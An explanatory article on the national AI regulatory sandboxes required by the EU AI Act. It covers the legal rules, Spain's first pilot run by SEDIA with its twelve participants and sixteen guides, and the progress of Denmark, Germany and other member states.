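# Who runs the national AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act

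## What the law requires and who may run a sandbox

An AI regulatory sandbox is a framework that a public authority sets up so that companies can develop, train, validate or test new AI systems under its supervision for a limited time, before those systems go on the market or into use. Articles 57 and 58 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, set the rules for these sandboxes. Each of the 27 member states must have at least one in operation by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed that deadline from 2 August 2026. Spain was the first member state to run a sandbox.

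The idea comes from British financial regulation. In 2016 the Financial Conduct Authority, a UK financial regulator, opened a sandbox where firms could test new products on a limited number of real customers while the regulator watched for harm. Financial regulators elsewhere copied the scheme. The European Commission, the EU's executive, applied the idea to artificial intelligence in its April 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

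Under the AI Act, the authority mostly gives guidance, whereas regulators in some other fields may suspend particular rules during a trial. The need for guidance comes mainly from the requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are systems for a listed sensitive use, such as recruitment or credit scoring, and systems in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The provider is the company or body that develops a system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show through a conformity assessment that it meets the Act's requirements, and it can be hard to tell what these mean in practice for a new kind of system. Article 59 does relax the rules in one respect by letting participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, inside a sandbox and under strict conditions, if they are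 developing a system in the public interest in an area such as public health or transport safety.

The Commission adopted common rules for all AI regulatory sandboxes on 10 November 2026, in Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/2487 (the Sandbox Implementing Regulation). The Commission wrote in the preamble that any provider within the scope of the AI Act should be able to apply, and that projects should concentrate on questions where the law is uncertain (reprinted by the Norwegian legal database Europalov in *KI-forordningen*, 2026). But makers of cars, aircraft and, since the Omnibus, machinery can bring a high-risk system to a sandbox only to the extent that the separate laws for those products have incorporated the AI Act's requirements.

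### Who may run a sandbox

Each member state must have a sandbox, and its national competent authorities must set it up. These authorities, which the state designates to apply the Act, include notifying authorities and market surveillance authorities. A notifying authority approves and monitors notified bodies, the independent organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems against the Act and can order corrections or impose fines. A company may therefore take advice in a sandbox from the same agency that can fine it once its product is on sale.

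Several states may also run a sandbox jointly under a framework agreement, such as a memorandum of understanding. A joint sandbox fulfils each participating state's duty if it gives companies in that state access equivalent to that of a national sandbox. Regional, local and single-sector authorities may also open sandboxes, but these are in addition to the national one. In the preamble that Europalov reprints, the Commission also encouraged pilot projects in states that have not yet formally designated their authorities. A ministry or agency without powers under the Act can therefore already be running a pilot, although the pilot does not by itself meet the 2027 obligation.

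Two EU bodies may, but need not, run their own sandboxes. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how the EU's institutions handle personal data, may open one for those institutions and for EU agencies. Since the Omnibus, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that applies the AI Act at EU level, may open one for the systems it supervises. With some exceptions, it supervises systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, and systems built on a general-purpose AI model (a model that can serve many different tasks) when the same company or corporate group developed both the model and the system.

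The European Parliament and Council gave small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), start-ups and somewhat larger "small mid-caps" priority in any sandbox the AI Office runs. Few of these companies are likely to qualify, because few develop their own general-purpose model. A start-up that builds its product on another developer's model normally stays with its national authority.

If a project involves personal data, whoever runs the sandbox must bring in the competent data protection authority to take part in its operation and supervise that side of the work. The same goes for any other authority whose remit the project falls within, such as one that protects fundamental rights, and for bodies that give access to data.

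The AI Board, where member state representatives coordinate their work under the Act, does not run any sandboxes but influences them through templates and guidance. In its draft rules of December 2025, the Commission told authorities to take these templates into account. In the final preamble, it wrote that authorities should apply them and adjust them only where strictly necessary. National authorities must also report on their sandboxes every year to the AI Office and the Board. The Board and the Commission are to evaluate the sandboxes together, possibly with the help of an independent body. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), member states compared their experience with sandboxes at the Board's meeting on 18 November 2026.

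### From application to exit report

A twelve-person company might be building software to rank job applications. Such software counts as high-risk because recruitment is on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Before selling it, the company may not know, for example, how much bias testing an authority will later expect.

A company first fills in an application form about itself and its project. The European Commission's draft *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), the version of the common rules that went out for comment, set two conditions for entry. The applicant had to be a provider or prospective provider, or the representative of one from outside the EU. The system could not already be on the market unless the provider planned to modify it substantially. The company could apply together with a deployer, an organisation that will use the system, such as an employer willing to try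 it out.

The authority then chooses among the applicants. Under the draft it had to weigh at least these points:

- whether a specific regulatory or practical difficulty makes the sandbox necessary
- how much the authority and the sector could learn from the project
- the benefit to the public and to EU policy
- the maturity and economic viability of the proposal
- how innovative the system is

In the final preamble, the Commission took a broad view of innovation, so using an existing technique in a new field or finding a new way to meet legal requirements can qualify. SMEs with a registered office or branch in the EU get priority over larger companies if they meet the criteria. The authority may still limit places to the number its staff can handle. It may also focus on particular sectors for a period, so a recruitment tool could be turned down in a round that favours health care.

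The European Commission's draft gave the authority at most three months to tell the company the result and gave the company a right of appeal. According to the final preamble, an appeal should include the company's right to be heard and to see its file, and the authority has to give reasons for its decision.

Once admitted, the company agrees a sandbox plan with the authority. The draft list of its contents included a timeline with an end date, the project's aims, the legal requirements it will examine, any use of personal data, safeguards against risk, and a procedure for reporting serious incidents. If the company wants to test the software on real applicants, the plan for that test goes into the same document. The European Parliament and Council added this requirement to the Act through the Omnibus to simplify the procedure.

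During the project, the authority explains how the requirements apply to the software and supervises the tests. Because CVs are personal data, the data protection authority is involved from the start. The work can take place in physical, digital or hybrid form, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The Commission encourages authorities to offer a testing environment or refer companies to one, such as the EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities. Projects have no fixed time limit. In the draft, their length depended on the authority's capacity, the project's complexity and how much of the conformity assessment it was to cover. If a test reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the company has to reduce it. If the risk cannot be reduced effectively, Article 57 allows the authority to suspend the testing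 or the company's participation, temporarily or permanently.

At the end, the company can ask for written proof of the activities it carried out successfully. The authority also writes an exit report on the participants' activities, the results and what they learned. According to *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, in ai-act-law.eu's online edition of the Act, the report may be published only if the company and the authority both explicitly agree, and the Commission and the AI Board may read it only with the company's consent. A company can therefore keep its results from competitors, but then other companies with the same legal question can't learn from its project.

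### What a participant gains and what it still risks

The most valuable legal benefit is protection from fines. Under the wording that the compliance firm Prighter reproduces, the authorities may not impose administrative fines on the company for infringing the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of participation and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws, such as data protection law, if the authority responsible for the law in question took an active part in the supervision and gave guidance on compliance. Advice from the market surveillance authority alone would therefore not protect the recruitment company from a data protection fine.

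The company remains liable for damage. If the software wrongly rejects a qualified applicant during a test on real vacancies, that person can still claim compensation under EU or national liability law, even if the company followed all of the authority's advice.

Entry is free for SMEs and public bodies, but both may have to pay exceptional costs, and the authority should warn them about these in advance. In the European Commission's draft, these were costs beyond what the authority could reasonably expect from the sandbox plan. Authorities may charge larger companies a fee that covers the actual cost of the service.

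Leaving the sandbox gives no presumption of conformity, so the company cannot use its participation as proof that the software meets the Act's requirements. It does not give the company permission to sell the software either. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* notes that, under the draft, the written proof and exit report also lacked the legal effect of a declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider formally takes responsibility for meeting the requirements. Under the preamble, however, market surveillance authorities and notified bodies should take both documents "positively" into account and speed up the conformity assessment "to a reasonable extent".

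Even that is worth little to this company at first, because providers of recruitment software carry out the conformity assessment themselves and there is no notified body whose work an exit report could shorten. The report would become useful later, as evidence, if a market surveillance authority questioned the product. Whether such benefits are enough to attract companies is disputed.

### How the rules and the deadline took shape

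More than five years passed between the proposal for the AI Act and the common rules for its sandboxes.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| 13 June 2024 | Date of the Act, which enters into force on 1 August 2024 |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus on AI |
| 2 December 2025 | The Commission publishes draft common rules for sandboxes, with comments open until 30 December |
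| 8 July 2026 | Date of the Omnibus |
| 24 July 2026 | The Omnibus appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force |
| 11 November 2026 | The Sandbox Implementing Regulation, dated 10 November, appears in the Official Journal |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for a working sandbox in every member state |

*Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*, from the tracker Digital Policy Alert, gives the date of the Omnibus proposal. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the text in the Council's register. The common rules were still in draft then; the EDPS (2026) had commented on them on 6 March.

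The Omnibus came into force six days before the old sandbox deadline. In its recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the Act's wider delays to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. Publications from before July 2026 give the old date, including *From Blueprint to Reality* (2025) by FARI, an AI institute in Brussels, and the European Parliamentary Research Service's briefing (2026).

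The same law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. If the recruitment company's country opened a sandbox on the last permitted day, and the authority took the full three months allowed by the draft to decide, the company would have one month left before the requirements applied. It could keep working in the sandbox after that, but it could not sell the software until it complied. A sandbox that opens well before the deadline is therefore much more useful to such a company.

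On 4 December 2026 the Council also agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes for new products and services of all kinds, with common principles on matters such as entry conditions, liability and cross-border trials (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). The Commission had proposed it on 9 September, according to Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026). The recommendation is not binding and does not change obligations under the AI Act.

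## Spain: who ran the first sandbox and what it did

Spain's first AI regulatory sandbox began work in April 2025 and closed in June 2026. Twelve high-risk systems entered it and eleven finished. The Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence (Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial, SEDIA), a department of the digital ministry, organised the sandbox. The Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) had only a supporting role, though people often attribute the sandbox to it.

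### From the 2022 launch to the first call

The Spanish government and the European Commission presented the pilot in Brussels on 27 June 2022, when the AI Act was still a proposal. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, and Nadia Calviño, first vice-president of the Spanish government, opened the event remotely, according to the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC (2022). The trade publication ESMARTCITY (2022) reported that SEDIA presented the project for Spain. Carme Artigas headed SEDIA in this period, and the industry association DigitalES (2023) still lists her as secretary of state in June 2023.

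The pilot's budget was about €4.3 million over roughly three years, from the EU recovery funds assigned to Spain, according to the European Commission's *First regulatory sandbox on Artificial Intelligence presented* (2022). Tests were to begin in October 2022. The results were due in the second half of 2023, during Spain's presidency of the Council of the EU, and were to include guidelines for companies and supervision methods for national authorities. Other member states could follow the pilot or join it, and the Commission thought it might grow into a pan-European sandbox.

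The project missed both dates. The government consulted the public on a draft decree in May 2023, according to the law firm Garrigues. By October it had invited companies and experts to pre-register, as ESMARTCITY (2023) reported. The cabinet approved the final decree on 7 November 2023. SEDIA did not publish the call for applications until 20 December 2024, and work with the companies started in April 2025, two and a half years behind schedule.

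At the closing event in June 2026, Secretary of State María González Veracruz said the sandbox had let Spain get ahead and show that innovation and regulation can go together, according to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (2026). Spain did act well before Article 57 required it to, but a company that counted on guidance in 2023 had to wait until December 2025. One advantage of the delay was that participants could test their systems against the adopted AI Act instead of the draft still under negotiation in 2022.

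### Who was in charge

The sandbox's legal basis was Royal Decree 817/2023, published in Spain's official gazette (BOE, *Real Decreto 817/2023*, 2023), which made SEDIA the competent body. Under the decree, the secretary of state approved each call for applications and decided who got in. SEDIA's subdirectorate for artificial intelligence assessed the applications with help from its Data Office.

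AESIA would have been a plausible organiser. The government approved its statute in August 2023, and *Real Decreto 729/2023* (BOE, 2023) lists promoting real-world test environments among the agency's aims. The agency is based in A Coruña, has its own legal personality, and can inspect and impose sanctions. AESIA and SEDIA are easy to confuse because the agency belongs to the digital ministry through SEDIA.

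AESIA itself gives SEDIA the leading role, writing in *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025) that SEDIA promoted the sandbox through its Directorate-General for Artificial Intelligence, with support from market surveillance authorities such as AESIA. *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (2025), from the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, lists the data protection agency (AEPD), the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency (AESA) among the other authorities involved. These bodies suit the participants, who included a credit-scoring company and Airbus. SEDIA also appointed a group of expert advisers.

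The main officials on the Spanish side were these:

| Official | Post | Part in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Carme Artigas | Secretary of state, in post in June 2023 | Headed SEDIA during work on the decree |
| María González Veracruz | Secretary of state, appointed in September 2024 and in post in June 2026 | Signed the final selection and closed the sandbox |
| Aleida Alcaide | Director-general for artificial intelligence, in post in June 2026 | Took part in opening the closing event |
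| Óscar López | Minister for digital transformation, in post in April and December 2025 | Announced the selection and the guides |

### The terms of the pilot

The decree predates the AI Act by seven months, so its terms differ from those of an Article 57 sandbox. The government based the requirements on the Council's negotiating position of 25 November 2022. It opened the pilot to high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models, the last two being roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models. But the December 2024 call concentrated on high-risk systems.

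Applicants had to be resident or permanently established in Spain, or belong to a group with a Spanish lead member. A system already on sale could enter if its provider was changing it substantially. A new system had to be complete enough to reach the market during the sandbox or at its end. The government excluded military systems and several practices that the EU planned to ban, such as harmful social scoring.

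Participants received no payment. They had to comply with data protection law in full, without the special permission to reuse personal data that Article 59 now provides. They were liable for damage their systems caused if they had broken the rules or acted negligently or intentionally. Other public authorities kept all their powers. Protection from AI Act fines would have made little difference, because the Act's requirements for high-risk systems did not yet apply.

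### Twelve systems from 44 applications

The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2024) announced that companies could apply from 23 December 2024 to 23 January 2025, with an information day on 9 January. The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (SEDIA) then extended the deadline because of a fault in the ministry's online portal, according to its *Resolución sobre ampliación del plazo para la presentación de solicitudes*. Applications closed on 30 January with 44 submissions.

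Of these, 41 went forward to assessment. In its resolution of 6 March, the Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (2025) removed two duplicates and an application from the National Institute of Public Administration, which was not the provider of an AI system. Officials scored the rest on criteria such as innovation, public or business impact, explainability, and the quality of the technical report. Small companies and start-ups got credit for their size.

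López announced the provisional selection on 3 April 2025. Two rejected applicants objected without success, and González Veracruz signed the final list on 24 April. The companies and their systems appear in the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública's *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025):

| Sector | Participant | System |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena Artificial Intelligence | Credit scoring from bank transactions |
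| Essential services | Galician ICT research foundation (FCITICG) | Processing of transcripts from Galicia's 112 emergency centre |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Age checks at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Facial recognition in video surveillance of crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs |
| Employment | Shakers | Matching of freelancers with projects |
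| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detection of incidents in transport infrastructure |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Cybersecurity for remote management of electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Assistant that answers questions about operating instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain Technologies | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems with data from wearables |
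| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Patient monitoring through automated phone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Assessment of the risk of diabetes, obesity and similar diseases |

SEDIA wanted a spread of sectors, so it took the best two applications in each, provided they met the minimum standards. It then added Made of Genes to cover diagnostic tests, which fall under a separate EU law. Competition was hardest in medical devices, which drew 14 of the 41 assessed applications, including the one from Made of Genes. SEDIA's *Resolución de la Secretaria de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial* (2025) shows that the Galician health service was rejected in medical devices with 67.5 points, while Shakers was admitted in employment with 54.0. Selecting by sector gave SEDIA experience in more fields for its guides but excluded some higher-scoring applicants. Even so, none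 of the five applications from education, migration and asylum, or justice and democratic processes succeeded.

Nine of the 29 rejected applicants failed because their documents did not show that their system was high-risk. SEDIA applied the definition in its 2023 decree, although the AI Act, which has its own definition, had been in force since August 2024. The requirement also excluded companies that were unsure whether their systems were high-risk and might well have wanted a regulator's advice on that question.

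The ministry's figures on small companies are inconsistent. In April 2025 it expected up to 18 SMEs and 6 start-ups, including a French entity, at the sandbox's first meeting. In a second version of its June 2026 press release, the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública (2026) instead said the 44 applications came from the 18 SMEs, the 6 start-ups and a French company. The English version, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), has a similar sentence but omits the French company. These companies cannot have submitted all 44 applications, because SEDIA's own lists contain 41 different applicants, including public bodies and a large bank.

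The April figure is also too high to cover only providers, since just twelve entered and Airbus was one of them. It may include organisations that took part alongside a provider, since the decree allowed users of a system to do so. The number of SMEs among the 44 applications is therefore unclear.

### Training, adaptation and verification

SEDIA divided the work into three phases: training and advice on the AI Act, analysis and adaptation of each system, and a check on compliance. It planned to co-chair the first meeting with the EU's AI Office in April 2025. A ministry unit, the Office for Digital Spain 2030 and Internationalisation, was to support the companies, with technical advisers to answer their questions.

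Adevinta's software does much the same job as the recruitment tool in the earlier example, so it can serve to illustrate the procedure in the decree. After the initial training, Adevinta and SEDIA had to agree an implementation plan setting out which requirements the company would work on. The full list covered:

- a risk management system
- the quality of training and test data
- technical documentation
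- automatic logs of events
- transparency, so that users can interpret the results
- instructions for use
- human oversight
- accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

For a tool that ranks applicants, the work on transparency would mean helping employers understand why one candidate ranks above another. Human oversight would mean designing the tool so that a recruiter can supervise the ranking. SEDIA supplied preliminary guides, and companies told it where the guides needed improvement. The decree also provided for monthly meetings where all participants could compare experiences.

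The company then had to assess its own compliance and send SEDIA the documents. If SEDIA was satisfied, the company presented and defended its assessment. If not, the company had three months to correct the problems or SEDIA would end its participation. A successful company then had to set up a system for monitoring the product in use and report on how the changes had affected the gender gap. For products such as medical devices, the body responsible for the separate conformity assessment could observe the self-assessment.

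AESIA describes these checks as simulated conformity assessments. Companies tested their documentation, human oversight and technical performance, including robustness, error rates and demographic bias. The result had no legal effect outside the sandbox, so Adevinta would still have to complete the real procedure once the Act's requirements apply.

The ministry's press releases name the companies that took part and give the number of systems that finished, but they include no test results for individual systems. They don't show, for example, whether Herta's facial recognition became more accurate or how much Adevinta had to change. Confidentiality is one likely reason. Under the decree, SEDIA could use company information in its guides only in anonymised form, and it needed a participant's consent to present their practices as an example.

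### Eleven finished

At the closing event in Madrid on 12 June 2026, González Veracruz gave diplomas to the teams behind eleven systems. The ministry did not name the twelfth in its announcement or explain what had happened to it. Its December 2025 release had still listed all twelve companies as participants. Under the decree, a company could withdraw, and SEDIA could remove it after a failed check or reconsider its place after a major change in the system or the company's ownership.

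The ministry put the total investment at about €4.3 million, the same as the 2022 budget, or around €360,000 per admitted system. Cost per system is a poor measure of the sandbox's value because its main purpose was to produce guidance for companies outside it.

### The 16 guides

López announced the guides on 11 December 2025, and AESIA publishes them on its website. Two introduce the AI Act to general readers. Thirteen cover technical requirements, including risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity. The last is a set of checklists that providers and deployers can use to review each obligation.

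The guides are not binding and do not replace the law or future technical standards. A company that follows them has a documented reason for its choices, but a market surveillance authority can still find that its system does not comply. The guides are most useful while the European standards for high-risk systems are unfinished.

The guides are only partly a result of the sandbox, although AESIA and the ministry both call them one. SEDIA had preliminary versions before the companies started and used the sandbox to improve them. The guides were published six months before the closing event, too early to include lessons from the final months. AESIA said it would keep revising them and would update them once the Digital Omnibus passed. The Omnibus passed in July 2026.

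The Omnibus also made the late publication less of a problem. In December 2025, companies with systems for the listed high-risk uses expected the requirements to apply in less than eight months. The postponement gives them almost two years from publication to use the guides.

### What passes to AESIA

AESIA is responsible for the next sandboxes. At the closing event, the agency presented a plan to distribute the guides and open new calls under Spain's AI bill, which the government had approved on 26 May 2026 but which was not yet law. The ministry gave no date for the first call. The 2023 decree cannot be a long-term basis for sandboxes because it lapses when the AI Act takes effect in Spain.

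Under the bill, market surveillance and notifying authorities could create additional sandboxes in the sectors they supervise. For example, a financial supervisor with one of these roles under the Act could open a sandbox for credit scoring. Every sandbox would have to involve the authorities that make policy for the sector and those that protect fundamental rights in it. Companies would then get advice from more of the relevant bodies, but those bodies would have to coordinate their answers.

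The pilot has closed, so Spain needs a new sandbox to meet the 2027 deadline. If AESIA runs it itself, participants will deal with an agency that can inspect companies and punish infringements, whereas SEDIA, which ran the pilot, is mainly a policy department. AESIA's advice may therefore be a better guide to later enforcement, but companies may be more cautious about showing it their problems.

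## The other member states: who is in charge and how far they have got

In June 2025 Spain was the only member state running an AI regulatory sandbox designed for the AI Act, and it was still the only one in May 2026, a month before its pilot closed. Denmark has had an AI sandbox since 2023, but it began by giving advice on data protection. In July 2026, after a ten-month simulation, Germany passed a law that makes its network regulator responsible for a sandbox. In mid-2025 most other states were still drafting laws or had published no detailed plan.

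### The count of 2025

The latest state-by-state count is in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) by Deirdre Ahern, a legal scholar at Trinity College Dublin. It draws on what national authorities and lawyers had published by June 2025. One sandbox was running, in Spain. Five states were setting one up, four had announced that they intended to, and 16 had no detailed public plan.

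These figures add up to 26 because Greece is missing from all four lists, so its position in mid-2025 is unclear. The European Parliamentary Research Service repeated the figures in 2026 without noting the omission.

Ahern's count is better evidence of what governments had announced than of what their agencies could do, because a state with no published plan could still be working on one. The group of 16 includes Germany, where a simulated sandbox had started in May 2025, and Denmark, where two agencies had already completed a round of advice with real projects.

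Ahern also suggests that experience with a financial sandbox may have helped some states plan earlier. She finds such experience in seven of the nine more advanced states, but in only half of the 16 others. However, her three more advanced groups contain ten states, not nine. She also counts Estonia and Sweden as having no financial sandbox, although both are on her list of states that had one in 2024. With these corrections, the figures are eight of ten and ten of 16, a difference too small to show much.

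According to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026), only one of the 27 member states had an operational sandbox in May 2026, when the EU institutions provisionally agreed to postpone the deadline to August 2027.

### What kind of body takes charge

Member states have chosen quite different bodies to run their sandboxes. The choice affects what advice a company can get and whether its adviser can later punish it. Under the AI Act, the body leading a sandbox can fine companies only if its state has also given it enforcement powers.

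Germany, Finland and Lithuania rely on communications regulators. Lithuania's works together with an innovation agency. Communications regulators are used to applying technical rules to companies and checking products. They know less about medicine or recruitment, so they need help from authorities in those fields.

Denmark's data protection authority runs its sandbox with the national digital agency. The data protection authorities of France and Luxembourg have also run sandboxes on AI and personal data, according to Ahern. Product safety is further from these authorities' usual work, but they know the data protection law that most AI projects already have to follow, and a company needs their guidance anyway if it wants protection from fines under that law.

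Latvia plans to place its sandbox under a National AI Centre, and Hungary has announced an AI Office that would act as a one-stop shop. Spain is also moving towards a dedicated body, AESIA. Such a body gives companies a single point of contact, which Ahern thinks they may prefer to consulting many sector regulators, but it has to recruit much of its expertise from scratch.

Czechia put its standards agency in charge of its sandbox. Ahern suggests that involving standards bodies makes sandbox advice less likely to contradict the technical standards companies will use later. This matters because a provider that follows the EU's harmonised standards gets a presumption of conformity. But a standards agency does not normally inspect or fine companies.

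Ministries can pay for a pilot and change the rules for the next one, but they usually have no enforcement role, as with SEDIA in Spain.

### Denmark

The Danish sandbox is a joint project of Datatilsynet (the data protection authority) and Digitaliseringsstyrelsen (the Agency for Digital Government). The agencies set it up in autumn 2023 and announced it on 5 March 2024, with an initial focus on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to Digital Policy Alert's *Announced Regulatory Sandbox for AI by Danish Data Protection Authority*. Participation is free, and companies, public authorities and associations can apply.

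The two completed rounds admitted four projects from 41 applications. The figures come from Datatilsynet for the first round and from Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Slutrapport for sandkasseforløb med BrainCapture ApS* (2026) for the second:

| Application deadline | Applications | Projects admitted | Subject of the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2024 | 23 | The insurer Tryg; Copenhagen, Aalborg and Aarhus municipalities with the software company Systematic | GDPR |
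| 4 April 2025 | 18 | The children's charity Børns Vilkår; the start-up BrainCapture | GDPR and risk classification under the AI Act |

BrainCapture makes equipment for EEG tests, which record the brain's electrical activity and help doctors diagnose conditions such as epilepsy. It wants an AI system to sort recordings into normal and abnormal. Its staff would check every result at first, but later the system would filter out normal recordings without a check.

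Over four meetings, the agencies advised the company on both sets of rules. They concluded that the product was most likely an AI system rather than a general-purpose model, and that BrainCapture would be its provider. The product could be high-risk, particularly if it became part of a medical device that an outside body must assess. On personal data, they warned that hospital patients can rarely give voluntary consent to such use of their recordings. The company might instead rely on a Danish rule for scientific studies, provided the work produced new knowledge of considerable value to society.

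The agencies stressed that their advice was neither approval nor certification. They gave it before BrainCapture had settled the design, so later changes could alter the conclusions.

Two overviews from 2025 describe Denmark's progress differently, and both are correct on their own terms. In *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches*, published on 2 May 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology, named Denmark as a state with an operational sandbox. By then the Danish agencies had finished one round, which dealt only with data protection. They added the AI Act in the second round, which began in June. Ahern knew of the Danish authority's work on AI and the GDPR but placed Denmark among the states with no detailed plan, because she was counting preparations for Article 57.

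Since then the sandbox has moved closer to what Article 57 requires. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen and Datatilsynet are both competent authorities under the AI Act, according to the Danish chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), by the law firm Bird & Bird. However, although they helped BrainCapture classify its system and identify the relevant requirements, they did not supervise tests of whether the system met them.

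Advice on classification is useful in itself and could have helped the applicants in Spain who failed to show that their systems were high-risk. Ahern would prefer companies to settle whether their systems are high-risk before they apply, with help from national advice services, so that only high-risk systems take up sandbox places. Her approach makes sense for a long programme like Spain's, but a few meetings on classification require far fewer resources from an authority.

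Denmark's current AI law has applied since 2 August 2025 and covers only enforcement of the Act's bans on certain practices. A broader bill was due in parliament on 17 March 2026, but a national election interrupted it. The agencies opened a third round of applications at the end of March.

### Germany

Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, must set up and run at least one AI regulatory sandbox under the KI-MIG, the law that applies the AI Act in Germany (Bundesgesetzblatt, *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The law took effect on 29 July 2026. In its announcement that day, the agency, whose president is Klaus Müller, described the sandbox as a central part of its support for innovation but gave no opening date (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

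The KI-MIG also makes the Bundesnetzagentur the default market surveillance authority. It can inspect companies, in some cases through remote access to their systems, and impose fines. The twelve-person company with recruitment software would therefore get advice from the agency that later checks its product. A bank's credit-scoring system would instead be checked by the financial supervisor BaFin, which enforces the AI Act for banks' regulated activities. The existing device authorities are responsible for AI in medical devices.

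To manage this division, the law requires the Bundesnetzagentur to cooperate with every authority whose field a project involves. The data protection authority assesses whether a participant may reuse personal data under Article 59. Other competent authorities can open additional sandboxes, and the digital ministry may set detailed rules by ordinance. The law gives priority to SMEs, and also to universities, research institutes and their spin-offs when a place would help bring applied research to market.

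German officials prepared by simulating a sandbox from May 2025 to March 2026. The Bundesnetzagentur ran the simulation with the Hessian digital ministry, under Kristina Sinemus, and the federal data protection commissioner, Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider. They worked through two cases from medical AI start-ups. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Trilateral pilot project for AI regulatory sandbox simulation successfully concluded* (2026), one result was a roadmap showing how the AI Act and the Medical Devices Regulation fit together for a device that contains a high-risk AI system.

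For a real sandbox, the partners recommended choosing projects that raise open legal questions, often under several laws, and have a wide range of possible uses. They also wanted authorities to assess how mature a system is before deciding what support to give. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre for responsible digitalisation, adds that the pilot helped define which services a sandbox should offer and how to organise it. Two cases from one sector are a narrow basis for such conclusions, and a simulation cannot show how companies behave when the agency they are dealing with can fine them.

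The federal health ministry has separate plans for AI sandboxes in health care. In May 2026 it asked the market for information on setting them up (Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, 2026). The KI-MIG does not list the ministry as a competent authority, so it would probably need to partner with a competent authority for these to count as sandboxes under the AI Act.

### Finland, Lithuania, Sweden and Malta

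Finland was among the states furthest ahead in Ahern's count. The government had consulted the public on draft rules and expected them to take effect on 1 February 2026. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, was to run the sandbox. But if The Regulatory Review's figure for May 2026 is right, Traficom had not opened the sandbox by then.

Lithuania's economy ministry announced in October 2024 that it would create a sandbox to speed up the application of the AI Act. Ahern says the Innovation Agency, the Communications Regulatory Authority and the Seimas will run it, but the Seimas is the country's parliament, so its role is more likely to be passing the necessary laws. Lithuania changed its rules in early 2025 to advance the project.

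Sweden's preparations have concentrated on the public sector. Cullen International (2024), a firm that monitors regulation, reported in July 2024 that the data protection authority would join a pilot to help public bodies prepare for the AI Act. In February 2026, eSam, through which Swedish public agencies cooperate on digital matters, published *AI-regulatorisk sandlåda* (2026), its final report on what is probably the same pilot. Ahern also counted Sweden among the 16 states without a detailed plan, so at least three of those states had practical work under way or in preparation.

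Malta's Digital Innovation Authority has run a Technology Assurance Sandbox since 2022. Ahern considers the sandbox well placed to cover the AI Act's requirements, but she found no detailed plan to use it that way.

### The remaining states

The information below comes from Ahern's count. Some of these states have probably made progress since, particularly those that were already drafting laws.

| State | Authority or body involved | Status | Date of information |
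|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | National AI Centre | Enabling law passed in 2025 | June 2025 |
| Poland | Ministry of Digital Affairs, drafting the law | Draft revised in February 2025 after consultation | June 2025 |
| Croatia | None named | Law in preparation | June 2025 |
| Czechia | Czech Standards Agency | Plans developed | June 2025 |
| Hungary | Planned AI Office | Intention announced | June 2025 |
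| Luxembourg | None named; single point of contact planned | Government committed to legislation | June 2025 |
| Netherlands | None named | Plans developed | June 2025 |
| France | None named; data protection authority has sandbox experience | No detailed plan published | June 2025 |
| Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Estonia, Ireland, Italy, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia | None named | No detailed plan published | June 2025 |
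| Greece | None named | Missing from the count | Unknown |

### Joint sandboxes and EU support

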